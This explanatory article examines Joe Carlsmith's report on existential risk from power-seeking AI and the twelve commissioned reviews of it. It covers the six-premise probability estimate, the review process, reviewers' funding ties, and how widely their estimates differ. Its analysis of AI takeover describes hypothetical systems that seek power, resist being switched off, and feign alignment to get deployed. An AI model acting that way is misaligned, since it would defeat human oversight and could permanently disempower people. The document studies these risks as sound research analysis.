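# The commissioned reviews of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"

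## The report and its six-step estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a long report that Joe Carlsmith wrote while working as a research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It examines the danger that people will build AI systems able to plan and act for themselves, lose control of them, and permanently lose power over their own future. Carlsmith split the argument for this danger into six steps, gave each step a probability and multiplied the six together. In the April 2021 draft, the result was about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 (he has since raised the figure above 10%). Open Philanthropy later asked outside readers for written reviews of the draft and published the ones it could make public. Some reviewers put the risk far below Carlsmith's figure and some far above it.

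### The foundation and its worldview investigations

Open Philanthropy researches causes and advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in 2017, but for most of its history it worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its grants go to global health, farm animal welfare, housing reform and pandemic preparedness, among other causes, and since 2015 to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and reported that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

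Open Philanthropy gives far more to AI safety than any other donor. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses from public information, estimates that the foundation gave about $400 million in 2025 and the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, about $60 million. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the foundation acknowledged that it and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic money in the field. These figures come from more than four years after Carlsmith's draft, so they are only a rough guide to the foundation's standing in 2021.

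The draft came out of a project the staff called "worldview investigations". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, described its purpose in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*. The foundation chose its causes partly because of debatable beliefs, and it wanted to identify those beliefs, examine the arguments on each side, and write them up so that outsiders could follow and criticise the reasoning. His example was the belief that "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. He wrote that he would count it as a major benefit if either the foundation or people who disagreed with it changed their minds.

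The work went slowly because the questions drew on several fields without belonging to any one of them, so each analyst had to learn large literatures without hope of becoming an expert in any. The first reports on AI dealt mostly with when transformative AI might arrive. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky announced that the team was turning to the risks such AI might pose, and Carlsmith's draft was part of that change. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written in 2025, Carlsmith recalled an early summary of the team's hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He also recalled the team's goal that a thoughtful person who did not trust the foundation's staff should still be able to understand its views on AI, and either come to share them or point out the mistake. The team expected few people to read that closely, but thought the opportunity was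 worth providing.

Carlsmith presented the draft as his own work and not the institution's position, writing that "the views expressed here are my own". When he announced it, he called those views rough and unstable. The numbers should be treated as his own, but the project existed to inform the foundation's spending, Carlsmith wrote the draft as part of his job there, and he thanked Karnofsky among others for comments on earlier versions.

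### APS systems and power-seeking

Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of "existential catastrophe", the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so might other outcomes from which humanity could never recover. He starts from the simple idea that intelligent agents can transform their surroundings to suit their goals, as humans have, so building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". Some writers support this by noting that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive, since chimpanzees are cleverer than mice and never controlled the fate of mice. Humans will also have a good deal of control over how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees had none over human evolution.

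The systems he has in mind have three properties, and he calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political or military strategy, and persuasion.
- Agentic planning: the system makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
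- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the physical environment. Such a system could predict, roughly as accurately as a person, how events would unfold if it resisted being switched off, and would use the same knowledge in its planning.

A system can have some of the three properties without the others. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans ahead, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not an agentic planner if it isn't choosing its output to advance some objective of its own. The definition also requires less than superintelligence or the ability to do everything a human can. Carlsmith made it undemanding on purpose, and he warns that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening.

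Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as having more computing power or not being switched off. The whole argument depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find power useful and so would tend to seek it. This would apply to any system that has an objective power would serve and can see that it would, even if the system doesn't want power for its own sake.

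Carlsmith calls a system's behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives. Power-seeking misalignment is the tendency to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend. He singles it out because a capable system that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He thinks other kinds of misaligned system may do a lot of damage but will not resist when someone tries to stop them, which makes it much harder to see how the damage could reach an existential scale.

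### The six premises and the multiplication

Each of the six premises has a conditional probability, which is the chance that one thing is true assuming another is. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 50%, and the chance that the umpires call off a cricket match if it rains is 60%. The chance that it rains and they call off the match is 50% × 60%, or 30%. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where the bar means "given".

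Each of Carlsmith's probabilities is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The last column below shows the running product.

| Premise | What it claims, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
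| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, with more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
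| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith hardly argues for the 65% on timelines, which he bases on his own forecast, expert opinion and the foundation's earlier investigations. One of those investigations, a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that extrapolates from trends in machine learning and compares them with the human brain, put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 above 65%. In a 2017 survey of experts, the median chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on how the question was worded. Carlsmith invites readers with different forecasts to substitute their own. If one assumes that APS systems become feasible by 2070, the other five numbers multiply to about 8%.

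His case for strong incentives is that planning and strategic awareness will be useful, perhaps necessary, for many of the tasks people want AI to do. These abilities might also emerge as by-products of making systems more sophisticated. He uses "incentive" in a slightly odd sense. If people want tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer fireproof ones. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems do the work well enough that hardly anyone needs systems with planning and strategic awareness.

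Carlsmith is least sure about alignment difficulty. Developers using methods like current machine learning search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, but they neither directly control nor fully understand the objectives of the resulting system. Carlsmith therefore thinks it very hard to build a system that would never seek power improperly under any circumstances. But the premise concerns only the circumstances a system would actually meet in use. There, he thinks it plausible that training strongly against visible power-seeking would help a lot, provided people keep some control over what the system can do and where. The premise also requires that dangerous systems look good enough to deploy. Carlsmith thinks a system could achieve this by pretending to be better aligned than it is, but he considers this scenario fairly specific, since the system must care about being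 deployed and escape detection by people who will probably be looking for such deception. He also worries that people might deploy a dangerous system because it is very profitable and they overrate their ability to manage it.

Given the earlier steps, Carlsmith puts 65% on failures that do more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expects warning shots first, meaning early, limited failures that might prompt people to correct course, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on this scale. But many different actors will have access to the technology, some of them careless, and he is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change. Though he does not dwell on it, the numbers in the table imply a chance of more than one in eight that AI systems do this much damage through unintended power-seeking by 2070,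 whether or not humanity then recovers.

Carlsmith gives 40% to the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the disempowerment of nearly everyone, because that much damage is still very far from the end of human control. He thinks things would look dire by then, but the world might still correct course. He gives the last premise 95%, though he admits that he had not thought about it very much. This premise concerns a loss of power that people did not choose. He does not assume that humans should always keep power over AI, and he allows that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right.

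### How lightly to hold the number

Carlsmith attaches many warnings to the 5% estimate. Using low-end and high-end values for the premises, he got results from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day. He thought the premises were too imprecise for a prediction market, and he gave numbers mainly because they are easier to disagree with than a phrase like "significant risk."

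Some of the warnings concern the method. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so set the later probabilities too low. They may also avoid very high probabilities, in which case every extra premise makes the product too low. Critics call this sort of error the multiple-stage fallacy. To check for it, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives roughly 5%. The 35% replaces the 40% on alignment difficulty. It is lower because the shorter version no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them fewer dangerous systems would look worth deploying. He also restated the argument in terms of things going well and got about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. He didn't think these checks proved much, since by then he was used to thinking in the six steps and had adjusted the numbers to agree.

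The 5% is also a lower bound on the risk of a power-seeking catastrophe, because one could happen even if one of the premises is false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The figure excludes other AI catastrophes, such as AI putting too much power in the hands of the wrong people.

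Two of his doubts instead suggested that his estimate might be too high. The scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about it, as he did, having chosen to work on existential risk at Open Philanthropy. He expected this to bias his judgement in ways he could not easily correct.

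The charge of imposed consensus rests on Open Philanthropy's position as the largest funder of AI safety work. A researcher who hopes for a grant has a reason, apart from the arguments, to agree with a view that the foundation's staff developed to guide its giving. If most of the field then holds that view, it is impossible to tell from the agreement alone whether the arguments persuaded people or the funding favoured those who already believed it.

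## Who reviewed the report, and how the reviews were published

Carlsmith put his draft online in April 2021 as a public Google document and invited comments. On 16 December 2021 he published *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021), which linked to every outside review he had permission to make public. There were ten at first, eight by named reviewers and two by anonymous ones. He added a review by Eli Lifland, a forecaster, in October 2022 and one by Ben Levinstein, a philosopher, in July 2023, bringing the total to twelve. In October 2023 he added forecasts by 21 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

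Open Philanthropy treated expert review as a lengthy last step before publishing a worldview investigation, but the draft of Carlsmith's report was public for about eight months before the reviews were. Anyone who read it in the summer of 2021 saw the 5% estimate without the reviewers' objections. Carlsmith has since added a link to the reviews on the first page, above the abstract.

Open Philanthropy also published outside reviewers' responses to two other reports from the same project, both written in 2021 by Tom Davidson, a colleague of Carlsmith's. In one, Davidson considered whether advanced AI could cause explosive economic growth (around 30% a year). In the other, he used "semi-informative priors" to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. These priors draw on such things as how long people have been working on the problem and largely ignore how much progress they have made.

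In his announcement, Carlsmith does not say how many people the foundation approached or why it chose them, beyond the phrase "from various sources". It is also unclear whether the reviewers received a fee, since neither the announcement nor the form they filled in covers payment.

### The form

The form had twenty questions. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner 2021) is a completed copy dated 10 August 2021. Eleven questions were for comments, seven were for probabilities, and the last two were about permission to publish. For most steps of the argument, the form had a short summary of Carlsmith's reasoning, a question about whether the reviewer found it persuasive, and then the premise with room for a probability. Six of the probabilities were for the report's six premises, and the seventh was the overall probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios in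 which all six premises are true.

The foundation told reviewers that short answers were fine and that it wanted only "a loose sense" of how likely they thought the claims were. A footnote gave one way to turn a feeling of confidence into a number. For example, someone who would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than if Kanye West becomes the next president thinks West's chance is below 10%.

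Reviewers emailed the finished form to a colleague of Carlsmith's, who by default passed it to him so that he could improve the next version. They could also write to the colleague privately about anything they didn't want Carlsmith to see. Carlsmith offered to answer questions by email or on a call while they were reading. The process was much less formal than peer review at an academic journal, where an editor usually handles communication between the author and the referees and uses their reports to decide whether to publish. Carlsmith's draft had already appeared, so there was no such decision to make.

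At least one reviewer knew the draft well before he began. Garfinkel (2021) wrote in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that the report would have changed his mind more if he had not already met many of its points in earlier drafts and in conversations with Carlsmith. Carlsmith replied that Garfinkel's work on arguments about AI risk had been "an important inspiration" and that his comments on an earlier draft had helped. Garfinkel's review was therefore not a first reaction to the argument, though his overall estimate was still less than a tenth of Carlsmith's.

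The form also made it easy to borrow Carlsmith's numbers. Reviewers were supposed to first read the report, which contains all six of his probabilities, and the form listed them again just before the question about the overall figure. Aschenbrenner took three of his six answers directly from Carlsmith. He wrote "I'll accept Joe's 40% here" on alignment difficulty, accepted the 65% on high-impact failures, and said the 80% on incentives seemed right. He gave his own figures for the three premises where he definitely disagreed. Four of the twelve reviewers gave exactly 80% for incentives.

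A reviewer with no strong view about a premise might reasonably defer to Carlsmith, who had spent months on it. But a number reached that way isn't an independent estimate, and a survey designed to collect independent estimates would have asked for the reviewers' numbers before showing them Carlsmith's. The reviews probably understate how much the reviewers would have differed from Carlsmith if they hadn't seen his numbers first.

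The overall figures are also hard to compare because reviewers did not all reach them in the same way. Garfinkel multiplied his six answers and reported 0.4%. After the reviews came out, he commented under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that he had been a little surprised at how small this was. He would have guessed a couple of percent at the time, and he was sympathetic to the idea that the multiple-stage fallacy had pushed the number down. Daniel Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, but he gave an overall figure of 65%, partly because he distrusted the multiplication. Two reviewers with the same opinion could therefore have given quite different overall figures if one multiplied and the other made a separate judgement. Open Philanthropy didn't ask the twelve reviewers about this, but the superforecasters' version of the survey included a question on it.

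Garfinkel also found it hard to judge the form's premise about $1 trillion of damage separately from its premise about permanent disempowerment, because he couldn't tell what sort of damage to imagine. It could be a financial crash, a leak from a laboratory or a costly policy, and some of these would be much better evidence of a coming takeover than others. He would rather have estimated the chance of disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the damage premise was ambiguous, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without doing any damage.

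### Replies in blue and one spreadsheet

Each review is a full document, with Carlsmith's replies inserted in blue at the points they answer. Some of the replies are longer than the remarks that prompted them. Carlsmith mostly defends the report, but when Garfinkel asked whether humanity might lose power gradually over many years or in one disaster, he wrote that he would like to be clearer about this himself. He gave the most weight to two scenarios. In one, a subset of AI systems gains such an advantage that it takes nearly all the power. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power in different ways, without coordinating, over perhaps less than five years.

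Putting each objection and its answer on the same page helps readers see exactly where the reviewer and the author disagree. It also gives the author the last word in most of the documents. An objection can look weaker than it is when a confident reply follows it and the reviewer has no chance to respond.

Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, did respond. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) is a separate post, "published with permission and lightly edited", that does not follow the review form. It includes Carlsmith's replies and some of Soares's quick answers to them. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, summarised several of those answers. Because Soares wrote in his own format, he gave no separate probability for most of the six premises.

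Other reviewers continued the discussion in the comments after publication. Kokotajlo and Carlsmith debated how soon APS systems might arrive, and Carlsmith admitted that he had read one of Kokotajlo's premises "wrongly, and too quickly" and said he would correct his reply. Carlsmith ended up at about a 20% chance of APS systems by 2030, and Kokotajlo at 50%. Kokotajlo thought the gap made little difference to what anyone should do, but Carlsmith thought it might well matter, particularly if the danger is greater when such systems come soon. Garfinkel reported that he and Carlsmith still did not understand each other's views about what it means for an AI system to plan, and several further comments did not resolve this.

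This exchange also shows that the documents could change after 16 December 2021. Carlsmith said openly that he would edit his reply to Kokotajlo to correct a mistake, so the text online today may differ from the text first published.

A public spreadsheet summarizes the twelve reviews, with one row per reviewer. Each row gives the reviewer's main objections in brief, their probability for each premise, their overall probability and a link to the full review. Carlsmith's numbers are in the last row for comparison. The column headings are short labels such as "Timelines", so readers have to open one of the forms to learn what the reviewers were estimating.

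According to the heading of the spreadsheet's overall column, the figures were not necessarily calculated from the six premises. Some cells are empty or marked as uncertain, mostly those for the reviewer called "Anonymous 2". A remark beside that reviewer's very low probability for the last premise notes that they may have misread the premise, so quoting the number without the remark could misrepresent their view.

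### The reviews that are missing

The twelve published reviews are those whose writers agreed to publication. Carlsmith disclosed that "an academic economist focused on AI" also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public in that format. The economist may have objected to the format, to publicity in general or to appearing in this particular debate. Nothing is known about their estimate or objections. There is also no public record of anyone the foundation asked who never wrote a review.

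The refusal makes little difference to the overall figures. The twelve have a median of about 2.75%, and a thirteenth, however high or low, could only move the median to somewhere between 2% and 3.5%. It matters more for the arguments, because several of the premises depend on competition and incentives, which economists know a good deal about. Aschenbrenner was the only reviewer with a background in economics, and he had just finished his undergraduate degree and described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate."

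Two reviewers were anonymous. Carlsmith describes one as a software engineer on an AI research team and the other as an academic computer scientist. None of the ten named reviewers was an academic computer scientist, so the only review from that profession is anonymous. Readers cannot look up this reviewer's research or judge whether their expertise is relevant to the questions. The foundation had told reviewers that it preferred to publish their names to give readers more context, but it let them choose.

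Two other filters came before consent. The foundation had to think of someone, and it probably thought first of people its staff knew or had read. That person then had to agree to read a long report and answer twenty questions about it. People who already worry about AI, or who enjoy this kind of argument, would probably be more willing to do that than people who consider the whole subject silly, so very low estimates would tend to be missing from the set. At least one remained, since the philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002%, but we can't tell from his review how many computer scientists or economists would have given a similar answer if they had taken part.

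Reviewers who looked ahead could also see the two permission questions before they answered anything else, and would then have written with a public audience in mind. This might have made some of them more careful, and others milder or less willing to give a number that friends or colleagues would find ridiculous. It is hard to say whether this would raise or lower the estimates, since 70% is embarrassing in some circles and 0.001% in others.

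The two later reviewers, Lifland and Levinstein, both put the risk above Carlsmith's 5%. This raised the number of reviewers above his figure from three of ten in December 2021 to five of twelve. Lifland could read the earlier reviews before he wrote his own, and he compared one of his complaints about the report's structure to one that Soares had made. His review is therefore partly a response to the earlier ones, which makes it less useful as an independent opinion, though reading them may have improved his arguments. Lifland posted excerpts from his review on 30 September 2022, two weeks before Carlsmith added it to the list.

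### Affiliations and funding

If Open Philanthropy's money shapes opinion in AI safety, it matters which reviewers depended on that money. The form had no question about grants or conflicts of interest, and the list of reviews includes the reviewers' names but not their employers. Writers on the forums where the reviews appeared did sometimes disclose such funding. For example, one who summarised Carlsmith's report there in 2023 began by saying they had received grants from Open Philanthropy.

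The table gives each named reviewer's position in 2021. "Not established" in the last column means there is no firm evidence either way, and a grant may well exist. The MIRI entry is the best supported, because the sums are on record. The entries for the two Oxford institutes are based on general knowledge of who funded them, not on a check of individual grants.

| Reviewer | Field | Affiliation in 2021 | Open Philanthropy money by then |
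|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Economics | Recent graduate of Columbia University | Not established |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance | Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford | Yes, to the institute |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI forecasting | Center on Long-Term Risk | Not established |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosophy | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Not established |
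| Eli Lifland | Forecasting | Not established | Not established |
| Neel Nanda | AI safety | Not established | Not established |
| Nate Soares | AI alignment | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Yes, to MIRI: $500,000, then $3.75 million |
| Christian Tarsney | Philosophy | Global Priorities Institute, University of Oxford | Yes, to the institute |
| David Thorstad | Philosophy | Global Priorities Institute, University of Oxford | Yes, to the institute |
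| David Wallace | Philosophy of physics | University of Pittsburgh | Not established |

At least four of the ten therefore worked at organisations that had taken the foundation's money, and the true number could be a good deal higher. The date of an affiliation also matters, because people in this field change jobs often. For example, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) lists Thorstad's affiliation as Vanderbilt University, but that doesn't show who was paying him when he wrote his review. Lifland's and Levinstein's reviews came out in 2022 and 2023, so 2021 isn't the most relevant year for them.

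MIRI is the clearest case of a funding tie. The foundation first gave it $500,000 and explained that decision at length. Its explanation for a later $3.75 million grant was very short and relied on an anonymous expert's high opinion of one MIRI paper, *Logical Induction*. When an academic who studies research funding asked how the foundation had assessed the grant, it said it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning, so outsiders had to trust a review they could not read. The reviews of Carlsmith's report are a large improvement, since even the anonymous ones include full reasoning.

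A grant to an employer is also a fairly crude measure of dependence. It may not affect a salaried researcher who could easily find another job, and someone with no grant in 2021 might have been hoping to apply for one, which the table doesn't record. You also can't tell from a tie which way it would push a particular reviewer. Soares and Thorstad both worked at organisations that Open Philanthropy had funded, yet Soares gave the highest overall estimate of the twelve, above 77%, and Thorstad gave the lowest.

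Nobody outside Open Philanthropy can make even this rough check for the two anonymous reviewers or the economist. The opinion of an academic computer scientist with no connection to the foundation would be especially good evidence of whether the argument persuades people who have nothing to gain from accepting it. The anonymous computer scientist, who put the risk below 0.001%, may be such a person, or may have held a grant from the foundation.

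## How far apart the estimates were, and at which steps

The twelve overall estimates range from 0.00002% to above 77%, a ratio of nearly four million. The table lists every reviewer's answers, along with Carlsmith's own, in order of overall estimate. The last column gives the product of each reviewer's six answers, for comparison with the overall figure the reviewer stated.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated overall | Six answers multiplied |
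|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% (unclear) | 50% | none | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% | cannot compute |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% | 1.7% (five answers) |
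| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5.1% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9.0% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 11.4% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30.0% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 44% |
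| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | >77% | 69% |

The public spreadsheet has only Soares's answers to the shorter, three-premise version of the argument, which were 85%, 95% and 95%. He chose the six numbers above "off the cuff" elsewhere in his comments, to see what the longer version would give. According to a note in the spreadsheet, Anonymous 2's timelines answer might mean more than 0.99% instead of more than 99%.

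### The middle and the average

The spreadsheet has no averages, so the summary figures here are calculated from its columns. The median is about 2.75%, halfway between 2% (Wallace and Anonymous 1) and 3.5% (Tarsney). The mean is about 17%. Seven reviewers gave estimates below Carlsmith's 5% and five above it.

The mean is six times the median because a probability can't go below zero, so a very low estimate can hardly pull an average down. If Thorstad and Anonymous 2 had agreed with Carlsmith on 5%, the mean would have risen by less than one percentage point. If Kokotajlo and Soares had agreed with him instead, it would have fallen to about 6%, because their estimates make up 142 of the 201 percentage points in the total. The mean also depends heavily on who took part, and one more reviewer as worried as Soares would have raised it to 21%.

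Some forecasters prefer a third kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds. Here it is the twelfth root of the product of the twelve odds (a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4). Converted back to a probability, it is about 1.3%. A very low estimate can pull this average down sharply, and leaving out Thorstad's alone raises it to 3.4%.

People who worked with Carlsmith's six steps have disagreed about which average to trust. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates let each of the six probabilities vary over a wide range. He argued that "means are misleading" when ranges span several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk was about 1.6%, and he thought it was more likely than not below 3%.

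*A model based approach to AI existential risk*, a 2023 post that presents an interactive model built on the reviewers' answers, replies to this. When six uncertain numbers are multiplied, more uncertainty about each one lowers the median of the product. If the numbers are independent, the mean stays the same, because a few high outcomes make up for the many low ones. The mean is the figure to use for the chance of a catastrophe. If you pick at random between a coin that lands heads 1% of the time and one that lands heads 51% of the time, your chance of heads is 26%, the mean, even though neither coin has that chance.

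The reply is correct, but applying it to the reviews assumes that each of the twelve is equally likely to be right. Readers needn't accept that assumption, and the foundation didn't choose the reviewers at random. The median better describes where this group stood, and 17% comes closer to answering "what if any of them might be right?"

### Dividing up the gaps

Because nearly all the overall figures are products of the probabilities given to each premise, we can divide one person's answers by another's to see how much each premise adds to the gap. Carlsmith's overall figure is about 230,000 times Thorstad's, which is the lowest of the twelve. Alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 400 (40% against 0.1%), disempowerment a factor of 80 (40% against 0.5%), incentives a factor of 4 and high-impact failures a factor of about 2. Thorstad was slightly more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the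 other two premises. He thought APS systems were more likely by 2070 and agreed that a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe, but he thought such a loss was very unlikely.

Garfinkel's estimate is about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's, and no single premise accounts for most of the gap. Alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 2.7, timelines for a factor of 2.2, and the last three premises for a factor of about 1.3 each. He and Carlsmith gave the same probability for the premise on incentives.

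Soares's estimate is almost exactly as far from Carlsmith's in the other direction. His six answers multiply to about 13 times Carlsmith's, and the largest differences are on disempowerment (a factor of 2.4) and alignment difficulty (2.25). Replying to Soares, Carlsmith guessed that he himself gave more weight to the optimistic possibilities on many separate questions, which left him with real doubts about premises that Soares put above 90%, "and this adds up". Differences like these do compound. If two people's answers differ by a factor of 1.5 on each of the six premises, all in the same direction, their final estimates differ by a factor of about 11.

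The next table shows the range of answers for each premise, using Soares's six numbers. Because Thorstad and Anonymous 2 gave such low answers for some premises, the last column shows the range among the other ten.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Median of reviewers | Lowest to highest | Lowest to highest without Thorstad and Anonymous 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 10% to >99% | 10% to 90% |
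| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 20% to 100% | 50% to 100% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 65% | 0.1% to 90% | 15% to 90% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 73% | 10% to 95% | 10% to 95% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 57% | 0.5% or less to 95% | 20% to 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 90% | <0.1% to 100% | 50% to 100% |

Setting aside Anonymous 2's odd answer, the reviewers disagreed least about the catastrophe step. Eight of the other ten who answered gave 75% or more. Anonymous 1 gave 70%, and Aschenbrenner, who thought the AI systems' values might be only slightly wrong, gave 50%. Even his answer at most halves the final estimate. The incentives step had the next-smallest disagreement. Eleven of the twelve gave at least 50%, and only Thorstad, at 20%, thought the premise unlikely.

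The reviewers' answers on timelines are spread much more evenly. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* fitted a curve to each set of answers, and the one for timelines was nearly a straight line, meaning that the answers are spread almost uniformly between 0% and 100%. The answers on high-impact failures have a similarly wide range only because Anonymous 1 answered 10%. The next lowest answer among the ten is 40%.

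Answers on alignment difficulty and catastrophe best separate the reviewers whose overall estimates were above Carlsmith's from those whose estimates were below it. All five reviewers above him put alignment difficulty at 65% or more, but only Anonymous 1 did among the seven below him (Anonymous 2 gave no answer). All five also put catastrophe at 90% or more, but only Thorstad did among the seven (Wallace gave no answer). Most answers on catastrophe are close together, so they affect the totals much less than the answers on alignment difficulty do. The other four premises separate the two groups less well. For example, three of the seven lower reviewers were at least as confident as Carlsmith that APS systems would be feasible by 2070.

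### The same total from opposite answers

The reviewers' median answers in the second table are at least as high as Carlsmith's on five of the six premises, and only slightly lower on the last. Multiplying the six medians gives about 14%, nearly three times his overall estimate. But the median of the reviewers' own overall estimates is about half of his.

This happens because most of the reviewers with low totals were very doubtful about one or two premises, and they chose different ones. Wallace gave 10% to timelines, Anonymous 1 gave 10% to high-impact failures, and Garfinkel gave 15% to alignment difficulty. One low answer greatly reduces a reviewer's total, but it hardly moves the median for a premise to which most reviewers gave 60% or 70%. Multiplying the median answers is an easy mistake to make. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* gives a reviewer median of 9.15%, which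 was probably calculated this way, because multiplying the medians with Soares left out gives about 8%. It isn't comparable with the 2.75%.

Wallace and Anonymous 1 are the clearest case of reviewers stating the same total, 2%, despite very different estimates at individual steps. Wallace gave a 10% chance that people would build APS systems by 2070, and Anonymous 1 gave 90%. Wallace put the chance that alignment would be difficult at 30%, and Anonymous 1 put it at 80%. If people did build the systems and alignment was difficult, Wallace thought failures costing a trillion dollars were nearly certain (95%), while Anonymous 1 gave them a 10% chance.

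Some of the totals are low mainly because the reviewer gave a low probability to the first premise, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. Dividing each total by the reviewer's answer on that premise gives the risk assuming it is true. Carlsmith's figure becomes 8%. Wallace's becomes about 17%, if his blank on the last premise counts as 100%, which moves him from well below Carlsmith to well above. Six reviewers are then above Carlsmith and six below. Among the ten reviewers other than Thorstad and Anonymous 2, the highest product is 170 times the lowest before this change and 60 times the lowest after it. Disagreement about timing therefore accounts for a good part of the spread, but most of it would remain if everyone agreed on the date.

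### How much of the spread is an artefact

Nine reviewers stated overall figures that match the product of their answers, apart from rounding, but Kokotajlo and Soares did not. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to about 44%, but he stated 65%. Soares got 77% from three premises and 69% from six, which he called "a decent difference" that illustrated the multiple-stage fallacy. He also thought that even 77% was probably too low, partly because a catastrophe could happen in ways that the premises exclude.

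Kokotajlo and Soares both corrected their estimates to above the six-step product. The other nine reviewers made no such correction, although Garfinkel was later surprised at how low his own product was. Using the six-step products for Kokotajlo and Soares lowers the mean from 17% to about 14% and leaves the median unchanged. The highest figure drops from 77% to 69%, a small change compared with the gaps elsewhere in the table. With either method, both reviewers are above the roughly 40% that Carlsmith got from his high-end values.

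Wallace's missing estimate for the sixth step matters even less. His first five estimates multiply to 1.7%, so his total could be no higher than that. If he had given Aschenbrenner's 50% for the sixth, his total would have been about 0.9%.

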